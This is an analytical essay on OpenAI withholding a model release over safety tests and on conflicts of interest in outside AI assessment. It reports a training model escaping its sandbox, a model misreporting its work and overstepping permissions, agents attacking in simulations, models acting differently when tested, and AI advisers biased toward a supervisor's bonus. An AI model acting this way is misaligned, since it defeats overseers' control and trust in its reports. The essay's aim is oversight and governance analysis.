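On September 20, a model in training exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

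During that halt, on September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company's annual developer conference was the next day.

### The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed

The fullest public explanation comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises her interview with the *Journal*, reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to overstep its permission, by continuing tasks without asking and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

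GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways, as it was better at finishing long tasks without help and less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it persistent. Persistence is much of what customers would have paid for, so the model's main selling point may have been closely related to its main danger.

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted a rule that allowed problems such as deception to block a launch, and it appears to have applied that rule in this decision.

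It is hard to tell how far the model fell short. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), which suggests a near miss, but the public accounts give no scores. Results for earlier models don't settle the question:

- In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than its predecessor and still better than a model OpenAI had already released.
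- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. On that evidence, being worse than GPT-6 Astra was more serious.

A reviewer with a conflict of interest can easily understate the chance of a catastrophe. Comparing a new model with the last one avoids the need for that estimate, because the reviewer only has to notice whether a score has fallen. But the comparison can't show that the last model was safe enough to sell.

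### Reviews at each stage

On November 18, OpenAI explained how it now reviews models before they reach the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next:

1. During research, the model trains and works in closed environments. OpenAI no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training.
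2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, with access to more of the company's systems.
3. In external deployment, customers can use it.

OpenAI now also asks for "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use. IT之家 reports that a new control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order, which may have been most of the delay in September.

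The early stages of review matter because a company can cause harm with a model it never sells. They also reduce the conflict of interest somewhat, because a review before internal use happens before the company has announced the model, so a decision to withhold it would disrupt fewer launch plans. But employees who want to use the new model in their own work have an interest in the result, and OpenAI expects its models to speed up its research.

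The post is unclear about who conducts these reviews. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't say which decisions must go to either body.

### Who decided

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's executives ordinarily approve or reject these recommendations, and the safety committee oversees their decisions. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the "effective approval right" in the California agreement, unless the committee approves each major release in a way the framework's summary doesn't mention.

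Published accounts attribute the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra only to "the company". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes it as "seemingly unilateral". Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The accounts don't reveal what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether Altman agreed at once, or whether Kolter's committee voted. Even if the committee did nothing, it may have influenced the decision, because executives are more likely to withhold a model if they expect the committee to stop it.

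Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Jain had become interim head after her predecessor left, and that OpenAI had put the safety department under Glaese, who was also responsible for research. Chief research officer Mark Chen said this would give safety engineers a say in model development and launches much earlier. The arrangement could also make it harder for them to resist colleagues who want a model finished, since both groups now answer to the same person. The withheld release is some evidence that they could still resist.

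Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said that outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made it (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Publishing the recommendation and the committee's vote would have partly met that need, with almost no downside.

### What the delay cost

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. That daily figure is an upper limit on what OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The actual loss was much smaller because its older models kept selling. The table shows the upper limit and two smaller losses based on invented percentages.

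| Share of revenue lost | Each day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ceiling) | $192 million | $5.8 billion |
| 10% | $19 million | $575 million |
| 1% | $1.9 million | $58 million |

A short delay seems more likely to cause a loss closer to 1% than to 10%. OpenAI had introduced two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and said more would follow soon (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). It also planned to train the same underlying model further for later versions, so it kept the value of most of its development spending.

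Competition could increase OpenAI's losses from withholding the model. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*), and Jackson mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Some of them may not come back. The training pauses also left equipment idle and delayed models, but OpenAI hasn't said how much this cost.

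### How the July attack changed the sums

In the background section's inequality, a developer reviews a model if p·r·s·L is greater than the cost of the review and the delay. The same reasoning applies to withholding a model until it is safer. Suppose withholding the model costs OpenAI $58 million and halves the risk of a disaster that would cause $10 billion of damage. If OpenAI expects to bear 5% of the damage (s), withholding the model pays only if the chance of disaster is above 23%. If it expects to bear 20%, the threshold falls to about 6%.

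The July attack probably raised s. Customers, judges and regulators would have found it harder to forgive OpenAI for a fault it knew about than for an unknown one. Its own tests had shown that the model overstepped its permission, and the release would have come two months after other models had done the same and harmed another company.

It probably also raised OpenAI's estimate of p. Before July, executives could dismiss an agent breaking out and attacking a stranger as a laboratory scenario, but a self-serving estimate is harder to maintain after it has happened in public.

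Legal pressure was already growing before the decision. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from launching new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

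Bonta sued on November 16, after the decision, so the suit could have influenced it only if OpenAI anticipated being sued. He blamed the July attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and called it one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The 80 incidents are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

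The suit names both the corporation and the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee was supposed to oversee safety. The two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, don't depend on the 2025 agreement.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about three minutes. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer it thought OpenAI had misled. California also wants a court to change how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies look more serious. Losing those profits would lower v, the value of a day saved, because a company gains little by hurrying if it has to give up the profits.

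### Did the review work?

Judged by the tests alone, OpenAI's review worked. Testers found a problem, and the company gave up a launch on the eve of its main conference. It also admitted publicly that the new model was less honest than the old one, even though this was awkward to tell customers.

David Robinson's account makes it harder to generalise from this decision. He quit OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his argument that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch with too little time for care, and that new rules alone won't fix this. He wants AI laboratories to be more like nuclear power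 plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson was well placed to see how launches worked, and his complaint is consistent with the shortened tests of 2024 and 2025. But someone who has to finish a report before every launch may feel more rushed than colleagues do. OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict him, since a company can improve its practices and still move too fast for those practices to keep up. One cancelled launch is also weak evidence about the pace of the others.

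The review may have worked because the July attack had changed what OpenAI stood to lose. OpenAI says it has tightened its alignment requirements since the attack, which supports this explanation. The same test results might not have stopped a launch in June. If so, the improvement may last only as long as the lawsuits and news coverage. A decision to withhold a profitable model after a year without a major incident would be much better evidence that the change is permanent.

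### Caution as a commercial strategy

Some critics think OpenAI also benefits from looking cautious. Chinese companies offer cheap models with published weights, and strict safety rules could hurt them more than they hurt OpenAI. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, calls the timing of the American companies' appeals to slow down "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both accept that the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

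Most conflicts of interest in this field encourage developers to understate risks, but a company that profits from strict rules may exaggerate them. Outsiders should check its warnings as carefully as they check reassuring claims. The suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated risks is more plausible for its lobbying than for its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have kept warning about Chinese models while selling its own. Instead, it disclosed a fault in its own closed American model, and withholding that model gave customers a reason to try competitors.

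The decision might still have made OpenAI's warnings more believable, or its technology seem more powerful. Jackson expected some people to call it a publicity stunt, and replied that many people in AI truly fear what they are building and that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. If he is right about investors, a stunt would have been expensive for OpenAI just as it was preparing to show its products to developers.

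Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks no private company should have the power to make it. Google, Meta and the other companies trying to catch up have strong reasons to release a model with similar faults, and OpenAI's committee has no authority over them.

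## Outside reviewers: who chooses them, who pays them and what they may see

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust both belong to the organisations they oversee. An outside assessor has no job at the developer to protect, so may be freer to report bad news. But the developer often chooses the assessor, pays for the work and decides what the assessor sees, and can use any of these to influence the result. The best evidence on how much these influences matter comes from factories in western India.

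### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

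The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, renewed every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely looked at them.

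Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
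- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these invented readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than much lower ones would have. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

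The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Better audits worked partly because the results went to a regulator with the power to close plants.

### Why the changes may depend on one another

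The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment or central payment would have worked alone. Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the other changes. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it helped separately, but they didn't randomise the comparisons behind that finding.

They do give reasons to think that the parts reinforce one another. Let g be what an auditor gains from a false report, q the chance that somebody catches it, and F what the auditor then loses. A purely selfish auditor lies when

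g > q·F

Under the old system, the auditor's gain from a false report (g) included the client's future business, and the chance of being caught (q) was close to zero. Random assignment and central payment reduced g, repeat checks raised q, and pay for accuracy raised the penalty (F). As an invented example, suppose a false report is worth 10,000 rupees to the auditor and the chance of being caught is 20%. To deter a false report, the penalty must then exceed 50,000 rupees, which is more than the whole fee. If random assignment reduces the gain to 2,000 rupees, a penalty of just over 10,000 rupees is enough.

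Leaving out one part could therefore stop the others from working. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors randomly but kept the old price, the auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is much cheaper than reorganising a market, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate, and others if they were high. Advisers paid for high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid than when they did not. The guessers discounted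 the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than without disclosure.

Advisers may have exaggerated because they felt a warning gave them permission to, or because they expected their advice to be discounted and wanted to offset that. Either could happen with an AI safety report. A developer that has admitted its interest in a launch may feel less obliged to be balanced, and most readers don't know how much to discount a low risk score.

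Later research only partly supports the warning. Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosing a conflict can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. But she and Loewenstein also found that when advisers could avoid a conflict, having to disclose it led many to avoid it, and their advice improved.

Expert readers may also use disclosures better than the people guessing at jars did. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which peer reviewers who knew about authors' conflicts examined the work more critically. Three of the paper's own authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the paper recommends developing audit protocols for AI companies. RAND, which managed the peer review, gave every reviewer the full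 list of conflicts and asked whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' businesses.

Disclosing a conflict of interest seems most useful when the reader can respond by demanding changes or choosing another adviser. A member of the public who reads the only outside report on an unreleased AI model can do neither.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so too. OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models:

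| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for 2027 |
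| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for the public |

The assessors will see more than most outsiders have. OpenAI promised them access, depending on the assessment, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at the company (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

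Transluce has published the most complete terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They differ from the reformed system in Gujarat on almost every point:

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat experiment | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | Random draw | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | Central pool | No fee from OpenAI, which covers computing, equipment and workspace |
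| Who checks the assessor's work? | The regulator, barely | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings | No repeat checks in the published terms |
| What may the assessor see? | Emissions, on dates arranged in advance | The same | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who receives the findings? | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Safety committee in full; the public after redactions, and only for released models |

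### Choosing and paying

Transluce removed the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting no fee, but access can also create one. An organisation that studies advanced AI needs access to the companies that build it, and OpenAI can decline to invite Transluce back. In the inequality, g is the next invitation. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, which it could lose if OpenAI finds the first report unfair. However, a report that is too soft could damage Transluce's reputation, and for a small non-profit that may matter more.

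The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Refusing such an offer suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor whose client might want to buy it has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that client. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which could help if they also cover assessors who hope to be hired.

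An assessor may also depend on the developer for other business. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to Scale AI, which ranked language models while selling services to some of the companies that made them. They saw no sign of bias in Scale AI's rankings, but simulated how it could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played rival companies that each supplied training answers and judged the results. One copy of a smaller model was trained on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 61% of comparisons, whereas GPT-4o preferred that copy in only 49%. Even without leaking test questions, a judge can apparently favour a client that has learned to give the kind of answer the judge prefers.

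Anthropic's rules are somewhat closer to the Gujarat reform, because trustees with no financial stake in the company must approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. But the trustees can approve only candidates the company puts forward.

### Certificates and voluntary promises

Lawmakers could stop developers from choosing their own assessors, but certifying assessors would not be enough. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, could serve one plant only for a limited time, and could lose their licences.

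Two Californian bills, in their 2025 versions, show the difference. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also have accepted reports of misconduct. That could have made bad auditors more likely to be caught, but developers would still have hired their own auditors. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers some protection in lawsuits over certified models. The attorney general could have taken a body's lack of independence into account. But if several bodies had offered certificates, developers could have looked for the most lenient body, as plants did in Gujarat, and the legal protection would have given them more reason to do so.

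OpenAI presents its pilot partly as a way of keeping its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, as ITPro quotes it, "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to police themselves. A voluntary promise can influence a company that has made it publicly, but no regulator has to receive the assessor's report or act on it, whereas the Gujarat plants cut their pollution because the regulator could act on a bad reading.

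### Talking to employees

The most disputed terms of OpenAI's pilot limit Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff. Apollo can suggest names, but it can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

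Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks employees matter because they point out what assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

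A short list of approved employees probably does little harm when many people know about a problem. Suppose OpenAI approved a random tenth of its staff. If 20 employees knew about a flaw, the chance that at least one was on the list would be 88%, but if only two knew, it would be 19%. The problems an outsider most needs help finding are probably known to few people, and OpenAI doesn't choose the names at random.

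Under a rule quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is fair in that an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also lets OpenAI hold back testimony it dislikes. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which should discourage refusals by making them embarrassing.

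Employees may still hesitate to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they could discourage others from speaking to assessors. All three researchers criticised the pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They know how OpenAI handles outside investigators, but they are hardly neutral after losing their jobs. Transluce itself supports their main claim, however, writing that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

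### Withheld evidence and unpublished findings

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, and a similar rule covers redactions from the final reports. These exceptions are reasonable in principle, since the training code of a leading AI model is worth stealing. But the company decides when an exception applies, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a stated security concern is genuine or a pretext.

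The assessors' main protection is the right to describe what they were not shown. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The coin experiment suggests that the public may not discount a limited report enough, even when its limits are disclosed. But the assessors' peers can better judge how much to discount it, and a long list of refusals would be awkward for OpenAI.

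That right may already be having an effect. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Readers who know this in advance are less likely to be reassured by an inconclusive report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to work around. If reviewers found a serious fault in an unreleased model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, the safety committee would learn of it but the public would not. The committee could act on the finding, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how it responded.

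Mother Jones argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a conflict of interest too. Mowshowitz is more positive about the individual projects, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That omission seems more important than any single restriction. The cases from 2022 to 2025 mostly involved skipped approvals, squeezed timetables and overruled warnings, and an assessor studying a model's behaviour could easily miss all three. To find them, somebody would have to compare the dates and decisions in the company's records with its published procedures.

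### Pollution has a meter

Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. If an auditor repeatedly reported much lower figures than the college found a few days later, the auditor was probably lying or careless.

AI assessors have no such meter. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and warned that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain behaviour. Two honest assessors could handle the same runs differently and reach different figures. Measurement is even harder for questions that have no agreed unit, such as whether a model would deceive its developer.

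Repeat checks therefore reveal less about the person being checked. Suppose that one assessor in five is lenient and that a lenient assessor misses 70% of real problems. Suppose also that an honest pollution auditor misses 5%, and an honest AI assessor 40%, because the work is so much harder. A repeat check now finds a problem that the assessor missed:

| | Chance that the assessor is lenient, after one miss | After three misses |
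|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 78% | More than 99% |
| AI | 30% | 57% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it would be hard to pay AI assessors for accuracy or punish them for errors. After three misses, a regulator could confidently dismiss the pollution auditor, but there would still be a 43% chance that the AI assessor was honest. A fine large enough to deter lenient assessors would also drive honest ones out of the field.

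One remedy is for a developer or regulator to plant a flaw in a test model and see whether the assessors find it. This would give a rough measure of their ability to detect that flaw. Assessors who did well would earn some credibility, though perhaps not for problems that nobody had thought to plant.

Random assignment would also work less well. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, so a plant had little reason to cultivate any one of them. OpenAI's pilot has four assessors with different specialities. If only one of them can examine a certain problem, a random draw will always pick that one. Paying assessors from a central pool seems easier to copy, because it doesn't need many candidates or an agreed measure of risk. The pool could also pay to train more assessors.

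The two fields do share one weakness, which is that a test can mislead if its subject knows about it. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment for the day. AI models may do something similar without their developer's help. UA.News mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. In both fields, an unannounced look at ordinary operations is more informative than a scheduled test, which is a good reason to give assessors records of how employees use the models.

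### AI models as reviewers

Outside assessors already rely on AI for some of their work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones). As the volume of records grows, both companies and assessors will probably delegate more. An AI reviewer has no salary or shares, so it might seem free of conflicts of interest.

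So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested a version of that idea in business. They asked eight AI models from eight developers whether a fictional company should cut spending on a project such as research. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, income was already on course to pass the target; in the other half, it would fall $30,000 short without the cut.

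Every model received instructions to be objective. Two sentences in those instructions varied to state whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and the request was addressed to that recipient.

When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with an extra 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. Some of the response to a missed target might be sensible business advice, so the evidence of loyalty is the difference between the two groups, which is 3.8 percentage points, or about $2,900 of a $75,000 research budget. That difference is small and only weakly supported (one-sided p = 0.065).

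Other results make the explanation more plausible. The bonus had no detectable effect when the spending couldn't influence operating income. In a follow-up, every model reported to the chief executive, and the effect was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 when it went to another executive. This comparison is more convincing than the main one because the reporting line stayed the same and only the person who benefited changed.

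Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when their supervisor's bonus was at stake, while the three from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Five in eight is not an estimate for AI models in general, since So and Imas chose these models partly because they expected them to respond differently. Several were small or old when tested in April 2026, and newer models may behave better or worse. Imas works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company made one of the three models that showed no significant increase. Both authors declare no competing interests, and they have published the data and code from the main experiment, so others can check the result.

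The remedies tested resemble those for people. A general instruction to identify conflicts before giving advice reduced the effect by about a quarter, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. Asking the model to consider all stakeholders barely helped. An instruction that named the bonus as a conflict and told the model to ignore it reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9.

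None of the trials involved a safety review, but a company could easily create the same situation by having an AI model summarise test results for an executive whose pay depends on a launch. Even without an instruction to be lenient, the model might find the launch date in the files and treat it as a goal. It would be safer to have the model report to the safety committee, remove information about deadlines and bonuses from its files, and name any remaining conflict. The simulation by Bansal and Maini also suggests not having a model judge another model that learned from its answers.

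AI reviewers are easier to test for bias than human ones. A company can give a model the same report a hundred times and change only the supervisor, whereas a person would remember the report. If the risk score falls when the supervisor is the head of product, the model is biased. So and Imas recommend this kind of test before an organisation relies on AI advice. It would cost very little and needs no agreed measure of risk, because the assessor compares only the model's own answers. But whoever writes the model's instructions can change them after the test, so an outside assessor would need to see the instructions the company uses in real reviews.
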